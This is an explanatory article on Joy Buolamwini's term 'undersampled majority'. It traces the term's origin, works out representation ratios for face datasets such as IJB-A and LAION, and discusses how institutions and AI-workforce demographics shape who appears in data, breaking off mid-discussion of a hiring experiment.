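# The undersampled majority: Joy Buolamwini's term for people missing from data and institutions

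## What the term means and where it comes from

"Undersampled majority" is Joy Buolamwini's term for women and people of color. Together they make up most of humanity, but their share of the data engineers use to build artificial intelligence (AI), such as collections of face photographs, is often well below their share of the population. Buolamwini, a computer scientist who studied face-analysis software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab, says they are also underrepresented among the people who build AI.

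The phrase reverses an older label, "underrepresented minorities," which colleges and employers in the United States use. In that label, "minorities" seems to explain "underrepresented," since a small group will naturally appear less often. Size can't explain why a group that makes up most of the population makes up a much smaller part of the data, so the cause must be the way someone gathered the data. The shortage can still be unintentional, because a programmer who downloads whatever photographs are easiest to get can produce it without thinking about race or sex.

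Women are about half of any large population, so adding any sizable number of men of color makes the combined group a majority. In a November 2018 Ford Foundation video, *Fighting the “coded gaze”*, Buolamwini argued that a technology made by and for a homogeneous group ends up "missing the majority of the world." The claim also holds within the United States, where people of color alone are not yet a majority. The National Academies' *Population Data and Demographics in the United States* (2023) puts minoritized racial and ethnic groups at 50 percent of Americans aged 18 and under. White girls are roughly half of the remainder, which brings the combined group to about three quarters of that generation.

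### Samples, training data and benchmarks

Most current AI systems learn from examples. To build a face detector, engineers gather thousands of pictures, called training data, mark where the faces are, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers whenever its output disagrees with the marks. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that counting every mistake equally, as some procedures do, can favor whichever group supplies most of the examples. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 training faces are light-skinned and 50 are dark-skinned. If an adjustment corrects ten mistakes on light-skinned faces and introduces five on dark-skinned ones, the procedure keeps it because the total number of mistakes falls by five. The error rate drops by about one percentage point on light-skinned faces but rises by ten points on dark-skinned ones.

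A benchmark is a separate, fixed collection that engineers use to compare the scores of finished systems. Gaps in a benchmark don't change the system, but they hide its failures. In *Artificial Intelligence*, her written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Buolamwini (2019) recalled the acclaim in 2014 for a Facebook system that scored 97.35 percent on a standard face benchmark. The people in that benchmark were mostly white and mostly male, and she asked "improvement for who?" about progress measured in this way.

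Training data and benchmarks are both samples, limited sets of cases that stand for a larger group of people, the reference population. Depending on the purpose, that population may be the world, one country or the users of one product. A group's representation ratio is its share of the sample divided by its share of the reference population, and a group with a ratio below 1 is undersampled. *The Importance of Being ‘Seen’ By AI* (2019), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), put women at 12 percent of machine learning researchers. Since women are half of the population, their ratio is 0.24. A workforce is not strictly a sample, because nobody selects it to represent the public, but the ratio can be calculated the same way.

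An undersampled group can still make up most of a dataset. If a group is 80 percent of the population but 60 percent of the dataset, the ratio of its dataset share to its population share is 0.75.

Face datasets seldom come from random draws. Researchers often use what Buolamwini and statisticians call convenience sampling, which means taking the images that are easiest to collect, such as photographs already on the web. A large random sample would almost never leave a majority group far short of its share by chance. If researchers drew 1,000 people at random from a population in which a group has an 80 percent share, they would get between about 775 and 825 members of that group 95 percent of the time, and practically never 200.

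### The white mask

Buolamwini came to the subject after software failed to recognize her face. According to Popular Science's *How this programmer and poet thinks we should tackle racially biased AI*, this first happened during her undergraduate years at the Georgia Institute of Technology, when she was programming a robot for a game of peekaboo. She finished the project with her white roommate standing in for her and assumed that somebody would soon fix the problem.

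In 2015, as a master's student at MIT, she ran into the problem again while making the Aspire Mirror, an art project that would detect a viewer's face in a mirror and display an animal or an admired person. Her teacher at the time recalls in Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* (2022) that she wanted to blend her face with the tennis player Serena Williams's. The software first had to find her face and map her eyes, nose and mouth, but it struggled to find a face at all. When she put on a plain white mask, detection became, in her word, "flawless."

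Buolamwini told the House committee that she had taken the face-tracking code ready-made from the internet and that it worked on her lighter-skinned colleagues, but that she could not see its training data or the details of the model. She could therefore establish that the program failed on her, but not why. Some listeners attributed the failure to physics, saying that dark skin reflects less light, so a camera captures less contrast.

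She answered in a talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019 (AI News, 2019). She had tested IBM's software for guessing whether a face is male or female and sent the company her results. When she tested it again, its accuracy on darker-skinned women had risen from 65.3 to 83.5 percent, and "the laws of physics did not change" in between. The comparison is good evidence that developers had room to improve, but it does not rule out lighting and cameras as causes of some of the remaining errors.

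In the fall of 2016, Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which researches and campaigns against bias in AI. Her master's research began the same year, according to the League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, and grew into Gender Shades, the audit of commercial face-analysis software that made her well known.

In *How I'm fighting bias in algorithms*, a widely watched TED talk, Buolamwini introduced the "coded gaze" as "my term for algorithmic bias." Later definitions put more emphasis on who is responsible. By January 2018, the term meant the way designers' priorities and prejudices shape AI systems (MIT Media Lab, 2018). At Stanford in October 2019, she extended it from designers to everyone with "the power to shape technology," whether or not they intend any prejudice. This last definition fits best with "undersampled majority" because it includes the managers and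 funders whose choices help determine who is in a dataset.

"Exclusion overhead" is Buolamwini's term for what she defined in her June 2019 testimony as the extra time, energy and resources that certain groups spend on fitting into systems "optimised for a narrow group but used in a universal manner." For example, a speaker may have to alter the pitch of her voice so that voice recognition will work. Buolamwini gave the mask as her own case in *Artificial Intelligence Has a Problem With Gender and Racial Bias*, a February 2019 essay for TIME, where she asked how much people must change themselves to function with such technology.

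Her longest example concerned Uber, which sometimes requires drivers to photograph themselves so that software can compare the picture with their profile. Drivers have to pull over to do this, and they earn nothing while stopped. One transgender driver reported getting more than 100 requests in 18 months and being suspended for inconsistent photographs. Ordinary accuracy figures would leave out much of this burden, because every check the driver eventually passed would count as a success. The detection of a white mask would also count as a success.

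### Dating the phrase

The earliest known trace of "undersampled majority" is in the curriculum vitae that Buolamwini attached to her June 2019 testimony. Under 2017, she lists herself as a speaker and panelist at the "AI Now Conference, Boston," presenting on "The Under-sampled Majority" in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. The event was probably the symposium held at the MIT Media Lab in mid-2017 by the AI Now Initiative, which researches the social effects of AI. Crawford and Whittaker (2017) published their opening address in *AI Now 2017 Symposium*. They named bias and inclusion as the first topic of the evening, but they do not mention her talk.

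So the first use cannot be firmly dated. The curriculum vitae was written two years after the talk, and its wording may date from then too. It also lists only the talk's title, so we can't tell from it how she explained the phrase to her audience. The date is still plausible, because the phrase describes what she was measuring at the time. In her master's thesis, *Gender Shades*, submitted on August 10 of that year, Buolamwini (2017) measured the distribution of gender and skin type in two face datasets, one of them a government benchmark.

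Over the next two years she publicly expressed the idea several times in other words. In the Ford Foundation video, she mentions the majority of the world and the homogeneous group of developers. Her TIME essay comes closest to the original term, using "underrepresentation" for people who work in technology and "under-sampling" for data. The phrase "undersampled majority" does not appear in the AI News report from Davos or in the body of her June testimony, where she used the conventional term and described Black women in AI as a severely underrepresented group.

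The phrase appeared in print that autumn, after she spoke at a Stanford conference on AI ethics. The Stanford Daily's *HAI 2019 Fall Conference* (2019), dated October 28, quoted her on the "poor representation of the undersampled majority," and Stanford HAI quoted the same words a week later. The student newspaper attributes the poor representation to "aggregate statistics" drawn from "supremely white data," a criticism of how people test systems, while the institute attributes it to systems based on such data, a criticism of how people build them. Buolamwini has made both criticisms, and the reports are too short to show which she meant in that sentence.

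Other writers seem to have hardly used the phrase. The two Stanford reports quote it as Buolamwini's and don't apply it to anything else, and there is little sign that researchers or officials had adopted it as a working term by 2026. Because talks are less well documented than print, she may have used it on stage far more often than these few instances suggest. Studies that measure the shortage generally use the terms "underrepresentation", "imbalance" or "skew".

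### Global majority, undersampling and people of color

The closest term is "global majority," which refers to the people whom Western countries call ethnic minorities and emphasizes that they are most of the world's population. *Underrepresented groups meaning*, a glossary by the diversity consultancy Fairer Consulting, lists women separately, giving people from "Global Ethnic Majority backgrounds or women" as examples of minoritised groups. Buolamwini's term also includes white women, so it describes a majority even in a country where most people are white. "Global majority" is accurate only when the reference population is the world or something like it. It also implies nothing about data.

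Engineers use "undersampling" to mean deliberately discarding examples from the larger group in a dataset so that the groups are balanced. Suppose a hospital has 990 scans of healthy patients and 10 of sick ones. A program that always answers "healthy" is right 99 percent of the time but useless, because it misses every sick patient. Before training, engineers can balance the two groups by throwing away most of the healthy scans or by repeating the sick ones. *A study of the behavior of several methods for balancing machine learning training data*, by Gustavo Batista and two colleagues, compared such remedies in 2004, and *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification* (2023) still cites it.

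In this literature, undersampling the majority is a routine step that means discarding examples from the class that makes up most of the dataset. Buolamwini uses "majority" to mean most of the population, whatever its share of the dataset. Undersampling in the technical sense can even raise the share of the people Buolamwini is writing about. If a dataset contains mostly light-skinned faces, an engineer who undersamples the majority discards some of those faces, which makes the dataset more balanced but adds no new dark-skinned faces.

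Buolamwini has since warned that sampling more people is not enough, though the word "undersampled" suggests that remedy. In an interview for PRINT Magazine's *Design Matters* (2026), she said the answer was never as easy as more inclusive datasets, because "accurate systems can be abused" and a society also has to decide which technologies it wants at all.

A term this broad can hide differences among the people it covers. Every Learner Everywhere's *Toward Ending the Monolithic View of “Underrepresented Students”* objects that American colleges put Black, Latinx, Indigenous, Asian American and Pacific Islander students into a single category, and then make decisions as if they were all one kind of student. The undersampled majority is a far larger category. It includes both a white woman in Boston and a Black woman in Lagos, even though a dataset may contain many people like the first and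 almost nobody like the second.

Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author on Gender Shades, describes in her *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) a lawsuit against General Motors that failed because of this kind of blindness. The company hired women as secretaries and Black men for factory work. The judges reasoned that because it hired both women and Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women.

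"People of color" is also hard to measure. Gebru notes in her chapter that the meaning of race varies by place and period, and she quotes the sociologist Ellis Monk on studies in which inequalities by skin tone among African Americans rival those between Black and white Americans. Gender Shades therefore sorted faces by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale from dermatology, and called types I to III lighter and IV to VI darker. A pale-skinned Korean woman is a person of color in Buolamwini's phrase but a lighter-skinned woman in her data, so a finding about darker-skinned women may not hold for women of color as a whole. The undersampled group is still a majority when measured by skin type. In an extract from her book *Unmasking AI* that MIT Sloan published, Buolamwini cites Nina Jablonski's work on the distribution of skin color, according to which most of the world's populations fall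 toward the darker end of most such scales.

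## How most of humanity becomes a minority of a dataset

If L is the share of a population with lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types I to III), and half of the people of every skin type are men, then lighter-skinned men make up L/2 of the population. All women and darker-skinned men together make up the remaining 1 − L/2, which is more than half whenever L is below 1. If darker skin stands in for "people of color," this group is Buolamwini's undersampled majority.

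Whether this majority is also undersampled depends on the dataset. Buolamwini's main example is IJB-A, a face recognition benchmark that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2015, with images of 500 public figures. In her TIME essay, she described a government dataset that was 75 percent men, 80 percent lighter-skinned people and less than 5 percent women of color.

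If we take the last figure as 5 percent, we can work out the sizes of the four subgroups from the three numbers. Darker-skinned people are 20 percent of the total and darker-skinned women are 5 percent, so darker-skinned men are 15 percent. Women are 25 percent altogether, so lighter-skinned women are 20 percent. The other 60 percent are lighter-skinned men. The exact counts in Buolamwini's thesis are close to this: 22 darker-skinned women (4.4 percent), 80 darker-skinned men (16.0 percent), 101 lighter-skinned women (20.2 percent) and 297 lighter-skinned men (59.4 percent).

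To compare these shares with the world's population, we need a value for L, and there is no firm one. Buolamwini's *Unmasking the bias in facial recognition algorithms* cites Jablonski's work on skin color without giving a number, but that work suggests that L is below 50 percent. If L is 25 percent, the combined group is 87.5 percent of people but only 40 percent of the data, a ratio of 0.46. Darker-skinned women are 37.5 percent of people and 5 percent of the data, a ratio of about 0.13, so IJB-A has roughly one darker-skinned woman for every seven or eight in a proportionate dataset. For darker-skinned men the ratio is 0.4.

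Lighter-skinned women are 20 percent of the data, 1.6 times their 12.5 percent share of the world's population. They are therefore oversampled, even though the term "undersampled majority" includes them.

### Choosing the reference population

Whether lighter-skinned women are undersampled in IJB-A depends on the guess about L. Their ratio is 0.2 divided by L/2, or 0.4/L, which is below 1 only when L is above 40 percent. The ratio for darker-skinned men rises with L and passes 1 when L exceeds 70 percent. All three parts of the combined group are therefore undersampled only if L is between 40 and 70 percent.

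The combined group's ratio is 0.4/(1 − L/2), which cannot exceed 0.8. The ratio for lighter-skinned men is 1.2/L, which is always above 1. So IJB-A undersamples women and darker-skinned men, taken together, whatever the value of L.

L is very different in the United States, where one clinical estimate puts 35 percent of Americans at types I and II and 48 percent at type III, for an L of 83 percent. The table repeats the calculation with both values of L, using the rounded shares of IJB-A.

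| Group | Share of IJB-A | Share of people if L is 25% | Ratio | Share of people if L is 83% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 5% | 37.5% | 0.13 | 8.5% | 0.59 |
| Darker-skinned men | 15% | 37.5% | 0.40 | 8.5% | 1.76 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 41.5% | 0.48 |
| All three together | 40% | 87.5% | 0.46 | 58.5% | 0.68 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 60% | 12.5% | 4.80 | 41.5% | 1.45 |

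Compared with this estimate of the American population, IJB-A has too few women, and lighter-skinned women are the most underrepresented. Darker-skinned men are oversampled, and darker-skinned people overall make up 20 percent of the dataset and about 17 percent of the country.

If we count by race instead, the National Academies' figures for Americans aged 18 and under would put L at about 50 percent. The ratios would then be 0.2 for darker-skinned women, 0.6 for darker-skinned men and 0.8 for lighter-skinned women. This comparison is rough because the population is counted by race and the dataset by skin type, and many Americans of color have type III skin.

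None of these populations is the right one for every purpose. The world is a fair standard for IJB-A because its creators aimed for geographic diversity. For a product, the relevant population is the people who will have to use it. Buolamwini's written testimony to the House oversight committee, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (2019), describes a dispute in Brooklyn, where 134 tenants of rent-stabilized housing opposed their landlord's plan for a face recognition entry system. More than 90 percent of the residents were people of color, and most were women. The vendor, StoneLock, tried to reassure them by saying that 40 percent of Fortune 100 companies used its technology.

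Those companies' employees may look nothing like the tenants. If we count people of color as darker-skinned for this estimate, the lighter-skinned share (L) of the buildings' residents was at most about 10 percent, and women and darker-skinned men made up at least 95 percent. A benchmark with IJB-A's proportions would represent the residents even less well than it represents the world's population. According to Buolamwini, the landlord had not asked for accuracy figures by demographic group.

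### Seven face datasets

IJB-A is small, and one badly skewed benchmark would not establish a general pattern. Buolamwini's testimony also included a table of seven prominent face datasets, with numbers from IBM's report on Diversity in Faces, a dataset of photographs that IBM had scraped from the web. The first two columns below are hers, and the last is calculated from them.

| Dataset | Women | Darker skin | Women and darker-skinned men together |
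|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 22.5% | 18.8% | 22.5–41.3% |
| IJB-C | 37.4% | 18.0% | 37.4–55.4% |
| PubFig | 50.8% | 18.0% | 50.8–68.8% |
| CelebA | 58.1% | 14.2% | 58.1–72.3% |
| UTKFace | 47.8% | 35.6% | 47.8–83.4% |
| AgeDB | 40.6% | 5.4% | 40.6–46.0% |
| IMDB-Face | 45.0% | 12.0% | 45.0–57.0% |

The last column is a range because the original table doesn't show how many of the darker-skinned people are women. The combined group is at most the sum of the two columns, if none of the darker-skinned people are women, and at least the larger of the two figures, if the smaller group lies entirely inside the larger one.

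People with darker skin are a minority in all seven datasets, at between 5 and 36 percent. Women are the majority in CelebA and PubFig, and close to half in UTKFace. LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), the benchmark behind Facebook's 2014 result, has the smallest share of women of the seven. IJB-C, a later benchmark in the same government series as IJB-A, has a much larger share of women than IJB-A's 24.6 percent, but a slightly smaller share of people with darker skin.

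If L is 25 percent worldwide, all seven datasets undersample the combined group, because even the top of every range is below 87.5 percent. The combined group is certainly less than half of the data in LFW and AgeDB. It is certainly more than half in PubFig and CelebA, so it is not a minority of those two datasets, although it is undersampled by the worldwide figure. LFW, IJB-C, AgeDB and IMDB-Face definitely fall short of the American figure of 58.5 percent, but the other three might not.

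CelebA's demographic makeup matters beyond face recognition because researchers also use the dataset to study fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found more than 200 datasets. CelebA appeared in 16 articles and was one of only nine datasets to appear in ten or more. Researchers who test a fairness method on CelebA have plenty of images of women but few of darker-skinned people of either sex.

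The table also shows shortages by age, which the term does not cover. Only 1.7 percent of IMDB-Face is over 60, and teenagers make up 0.5 percent of IJB-C, which has almost no younger children.

### Collections for image generators

The seven datasets predate the current generation of image models, which train on far larger collections of captioned pictures from the web. LAION-400M has about 400 million captioned pictures, and LAION-5B has billions. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on subsets of LAION-5B. Nobody chose the people in these collections individually, so one might expect them to match the population better.

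Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find and label nearly 200 million images of people in the smaller collection. The software labeled about 42 percent as men, 35 percent as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed. Women are therefore about 45 percent of those labeled as one or the other, a ratio of 0.9. The shortage is much smaller than in IJB-A.

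The racial skew is larger. The software labeled about 28 percent of the people as white, roughly four times the share it labeled as Black, the next largest group. It could not assign a race to more than half of the people, and it labeled more than 56 percent of the rest as white.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, reached a similar figure for the larger collection. They drew about a million web addresses, half from its English part and half from its multilingual part, and retrieved 464,161 images, in which they found 79,902 usable faces. Two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, each labeled 50 to 60 percent of the faces as white. FairFace labeled 57 to 61 percent as male, and DeepFace more than 70 percent. The multilingual part was somewhat more racially diverse than the English part but had a lower share of women.

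The two programs disagree by far more than the sampling error, which is about half a percentage point. For small subgroups, the disagreement can reverse the finding. DeepFace counted fewer Black women than one would expect from the numbers of Black people and of women in the collection, while FairFace counted slightly more. FairFace also labels white people correctly more often (93.7 percent) than people in the other groups (75.4 percent), so it is less accurate on the undersampled people it is used to count.

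People also disagree about these labels. When Girrbach and colleagues asked two human annotators to label the same 648 images by race and ethnicity, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The software's labels matched the humans' labels almost as well as the humans' labels matched each other. A precise racial breakdown of a web collection is therefore probably out of reach, although a white share of more than half is large enough to remain credible despite a good deal of mislabeling.

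For race, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues instead compared each of six racial groups with an equal share of about 16 percent, and by that measure Black, Indian and Latino people were underrepresented. But Latin America has only about a twelfth of the world's people, so Latinos would count as underrepresented even in a dataset that matched the world's population perfectly. Equal shares are a sensible goal for someone who wants enough examples of each group, but they don't measure undersampling in Buolamwini's sense.

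Similar counts would be much harder to make for text-only datasets, because most web pages do not record their authors' sex or race.

A head count also leaves out how people are portrayed. Girrbach and colleagues found that in images whose captions contained words about crime, the share of people labeled Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole collection, and the share of Black people was about one and a half times as high. Adding more such images would raise both groups' representation ratios but make their portrayal worse.

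### Objections to the categories

The term covers groups whose representation in datasets differs widely. In the IJB-A example with L at 25 percent, the ratio for lighter-skinned women is 12 times that for darker-skinned women. Adience, another benchmark in Buolamwini's thesis, is built from Flickr photographs and was designed to have about as many women as men. Only 13.8 percent of its people have darker skin, while 44.6 percent are lighter-skinned women, who slightly outnumber lighter-skinned men. Relative to the same world population, the ratio is about 3.6 for lighter-skinned women and about 0.2 for darker-skinned women. Relative to the American estimate, Adience represents the combined group almost exactly in proportion, at 58.4 percent of the data and 58.5 percent of the population.

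This could mislead someone trying to fix a dataset. Suppose an engineer replaced lighter-skinned men in IJB-A with lighter-skinned women until the combined group reached 87.5 percent of the data. The group's ratio would then be exactly 1, even though darker-skinned women would still be 5 percent of the dataset, with a ratio of 0.13.

Skin type, race and "people of color" are also different ways of grouping people. The TIME essay gives the share of "women of color" as less than 5 percent, but in her thesis Buolamwini had counted darker-skinned women. Another 57 women in IJB-A, or 11.4 percent of the dataset, have type III skin, and some of them may well be women of color, so the true share could be above 5 percent.

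The figure of 79.6 percent for lighter-skinned people in IJB-A also depends heavily on where the line between lighter and darker skin is, because type III accounts for 44 percent of the people in the dataset. If type III counted as darker, the lighter-skinned share would drop to 35.6 percent. The lighter-skinned share of the population would drop too, so the ratios would not necessarily look better.

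The labels near that line are also uncertain. Thomas Fitzpatrick's scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight, which a photograph doesn't show. Buolamwini wrote that its descriptions poorly fit people of Asian origin with fair skin and dark eyes, and a large part of humanity lives in Asia. For IJB-A, one person labeled one image of each subject.

Buolamwini and Gebru still had good reasons to prefer skin type to race. The meaning of race shifts, and a benchmark could include many light-skinned Black people but barely test how software works on darker skin. They argued that skin type is the better measure for testing cameras and face software, while race can be more suitable for data such as criminal records, where discrimination is based on the social category.

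The calculations here, the datasets and the software all divide people into women and men. Nonbinary people have no row in any of the tables, so no one can calculate a representation ratio for them. The "unclear" label in LAION-400M marks pictures that the software could not classify as showing a woman or a man, so it can't be used to count nonbinary people. Transgender people may be in the data under a label they would reject, because annotators usually go by appearance. Buolamwini told the House science committee that binary labels may "systematically erase" these groups. Adding more labels is not a simple remedy, because someone would have to guess or record a trait that people may have reason to keep private.

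Buolamwini's own practice is the best reply to the charge that the term lumps people together. Her thesis recommends that researchers report accuracy for at least four subgroups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. In her June 2019 testimony, she criticized studies that look at race or gender alone and cited the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who showed in 1989 that American courts had repeatedly rejected claims like the one against General Motors. A broad term can prompt people to ask who is missing, and they can then break the answer down by subgroup.

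The arithmetic partly supports this reply. For IJB-A, the claim about the combined group holds for every value of L, while the claims about its parts do not, so the broad term describes the most secure finding. But the combined group is a poor target, because a dataset can represent it in full and still have almost no darker-skinned women. A dataset in which each of the three subgroups has a ratio of at least 1 can't undersample the combined group.

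## How institutions decide who enters the data

A face dataset begins with a decision about whose pictures to collect, and most later steps can only remove people from that list. In *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini traces this process in IJB-A. Its makers wanted the widest geographic diversity of any face dataset, yet about three quarters of the people in it are men and four fifths have lighter skin.

The makers of IJB-A chose public figures, partly to avoid privacy problems, since the personal details of people in public jobs are already widely known. The dataset's makeup therefore depended on who holds such jobs. At the time of Buolamwini's research, men made up 76.7 percent of members of parliament worldwide, according to a UN Women chart, so a random draw from the world's parliaments would have been about 23 percent women. IJB-A is 24.6 percent women. The comparison is loose because not all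 public figures are politicians, but the decision to use public figures could explain almost the entire shortage of women even if every later step had been fair.

Holding office explains less of the skew in skin type. Buolamwini argues that former colonies inherited the power structure of colonial rule. In South Africa, her example, about 20 percent of parliamentarians would count as white, which is about 2.5 times the white share of the population (about 8 percent by the figures she cites). But four out of five members are still people of color. A random draw from parliaments like this one would be unlikely to be 80 percent lighter-skinned, so much of the skew probably came from the choice of countries or from later steps.

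Testing whether software can match a face takes several pictures of the same person, so a project may exclude anyone with fewer than, say, ten images or video clips online. Politicians whom journalists photograph often will easily meet this minimum, and Buolamwini argues that media attention favors those with lighter skin. She connects this with colorism, the preference for lighter skin even among people of the same race, and points to film casting in Hollywood and India. A count by race or nationality would miss this skew, because a dataset could include the right number of Indians but few with dark skin.

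Some projects also run an automatic face detector and discard every picture in which it finds no face. Detectors have failed more often on darker skin. Buolamwini does not say that IJB-A's makers filtered this way, and she thinks media attention would favor lighter-skinned people even without a detector. When a project also requires a minimum number of photographs per person, the two filters compound. Suppose the minimum is ten, and a little-known politician has 12 photographs online. If the detector misses a quarter of them, nine are left and the politician is excluded. A cabinet minister with 200 photographs would stay in even if the detector missed half.

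Modest differences at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, half of them darker-skinned. If 60 percent of the lighter-skinned candidates and 40 percent of the darker-skinned ones have enough photographs, 300 and 200 remain. If the detector then excludes 2 percent of the remaining lighter-skinned candidates and 15 percent of the remaining darker-skinned ones, 294 and 170 are left. The darker-skinned share has fallen from 50 to 37 percent without anyone making a decision about skin color.

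Labeling seldom removes anyone from a dataset, but it determines which gaps people can see later. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, her June statement to the House science committee, said that annotators often work with ready-made categories of race and gender and bring their own biases to them. Annotators earn little and may not know what the labels are for. If nobody records skin type, a researcher who downloads the dataset cannot easily tell that darker-skinned women are missing.

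Buolamwini uses the term "power shadow" for the trace that a society's biases and exclusions leave in its data. These biases can concern disability as well as race and sex. She notes that few pedestrian-tracking datasets specifically include people who use assistive devices, and she attributes this to a shadow of ableism.

The term covers situations that need different remedies. IJB-A misrepresents the world's population, and adding faces from underrepresented groups could correct it. The records behind Amazon's abandoned résumé tool accurately reflected the company's past hiring, so more records from the same managers would only have repeated their preferences.

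Buolamwini's explanation of the skew in IJB-A is plausible but untested. She doesn't count how many people each step removed, and without such counts one can attribute almost any skew to a power shadow after the fact. Other face datasets lend her account some support. CelebA, a dataset of celebrities, is 58 percent women but only 14 percent darker-skinned. This fits her remarks about casting, since a different kind of fame brought in a larger share of women than in IJB-A but an even smaller share of people with dark skin. A dataset of public figures doesn't have to be skewed, though, because Buolamwini later built a much more balanced benchmark from members of parliament by choosing the countries deliberately.

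### Who builds the systems

Buolamwini makes the same complaint about the people who build AI. In her 2019 TIME essay, she wrote that Black people held less than 2 percent of technical jobs at Facebook and Google, and that women made up only around a fifth of the technical staff at each of eight large companies Bloomberg had examined. *How to Fix Artificial Intelligence's Diversity Crisis* (Vanian, 2019) reported AI Now figures showing that women made up 15 percent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 percent at Google. Gebru recalled being one of six Black people among 8,500 attendees at a leading AI conference in 2016.

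Universities had similar shortages. *No computation without representation* (Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara, 2020) cites a 2018 survey of 169 doctoral programs in the United States and Canada in which 77.7 percent of computer science students were men, 2.0 percent were Black and 1.7 percent were Latinx. However, 62.6 percent of the students came from abroad. If the racial categories exclude them, about 5 percent of domestic students were Black, which is still low.

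The newest figures cover sex but not race. *Women 'remain underrepresented' in AI roles despite jobs boom* (Human Resources Director, 2026) summarizes a LinkedIn report on 27 countries. Women held 20 percent of Head of AI roles, 13 percent of top executive posts at AI companies, and 18 percent of jobs as Member of Technical Staff, a title that AI companies often give to the people who build their models. *Are women missing out on tech jobs?* (Bowman, 2026) reports that men hold 76 percent of engineering positions. These figures can't be compared with those from 2019 to measure progress because they cover different jobs and companies.

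Women made up more than half of the new hires in one job, data annotator, which is among the worst paid. They are therefore well represented among the people who label pictures but scarce among those who decide which pictures to collect. A headcount of everyone who works on AI would not show this difference.

Google's last figures on race are from 2024. According to TechRepublic's *Google Halts Its Diversity and Inclusion Hiring Goals*, 33.8 percent of Google's American employees were women, 5.7 percent were Black and 7.5 percent were Latinx. Black people are roughly 14 percent of Americans and Latinos roughly 19 percent, so each group's share of those employees was about 0.4 times its share of the population. The 5.7 percent includes sales, legal and office staff, so it does not show that Google had nearly tripled its share of Black engineers since the TIME essay.

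### Fewer public counts

The same companies may never publish later workforce diversity figures. Google, Facebook and Twitter began publishing theirs in 2014, after the civil rights activist Jesse Jackson pressed the industry to hire more women and people of color, according to HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025). In November 2025, Allwork.Space's *Google, Meta, And Microsoft Quietly End Diversity Reporting As DEI Pullback Widens* (2025) reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta, Facebook's parent company, had stopped.

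Google's parent company, Alphabet, also dropped a commitment to a workforce "representative of the users we serve," which had appeared in its annual filing every year since 2021. That commitment had made users the reference population for the workforce, so the company has given up the standard for comparison as well as the count.

Large American companies as a whole have cut back less on publishing workforce data. *DEI in Transition* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) found that the share publishing key workforce figures fell between 2024 and 2025, with the largest drop in reporting on women. Reporting on minorities in the general workforce held steady.

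The US government is ending a 1966 rule that requires companies with at least 100 employees to report the sex and race of their workers by job category. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, collects the reports. They have typically covered more than 50 million employees. In July, *Federal civil rights agency EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting* (Olson, 2026) described the proposal to end the rule, and in December, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reported that the commission had voted two to one to end it. The latest public data are for 2023. As of July, the agency had collected the 2024 figures but not released them.

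Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, argued that the reports may promote racial stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the proposal in July, said that ending the reports would weaken the agency's ability to protect workers. People studying AI lose some useful data, but the loss is limited because the form divided all jobs into ten categories, from executives to laborers, which were too broad to identify the people who build AI systems.

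### Whether homogeneous teams cause skewed systems

The shortage of women and Black engineers is a question of fair employment, and Buolamwini believes it also affects software. Fortune (2018) reported her view that "who codes matters," because more diverse teams can be more alert to bias. Kuhlman and colleagues argue that engineers may not think about how an image program will handle a skin color that is neither their own nor that of most people around them. They also cite a survey in which machine learning practitioners linked their blind spots partly to the lack of diversity on their teams. But they argue from examples of systems that went wrong, and we can't know from such examples what a different team would have built.

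Even if diverse teams notice more problems, they may not build less biased models, because a team might see a fault and still be unable to fix it.

Buolamwini discovered the failure of face detection because it happened to her and not to her colleagues. After Gender Shades drew publicity, she spoke with people inside various companies, including some she had not audited. She told the House committee that she kept hearing one of three stories.

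In some companies, the team did not know how biased its product was. It could hire from a competitive pool of talent, but nobody had thought to analyze skin type. In others, junior employees had seen signs of trouble, but senior managers had not made the problem a priority. One head of quality assurance regretted that the company had not tested its product on darker-skinned faces. It had not done so because the tests would have taken more effort than it needed to make a sale.

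The remaining story, which Buolamwini titled "Diverse Leadership Does Not Provide Immunity," came from companies with executives of color. Some of these executives knew about the bias from personal experience and were working against it, but their products stayed biased, partly because the best existing models and the most readily available data were biased.

A more diverse team would have helped most directly where nobody had noticed the problem. The junior employees who had noticed it lacked authority, and the executives, who had authority, lacked good data. These accounts are secondhand, include no company names or numbers, and come from people willing to talk to a critic of their industry. The story about executives is somewhat more credible than the others because it is awkward for Buolamwini, who campaigns for diverse hiring. She accepts that diversity, though necessary for bringing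 problems to light, is only "a starting point."

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested the claim about building with a randomized experiment. They recruited about 400 engineers, mostly from a machine learning bootcamp at a large university, along with 60 freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's math test scores from biographical details like those in a job application. The programs then made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

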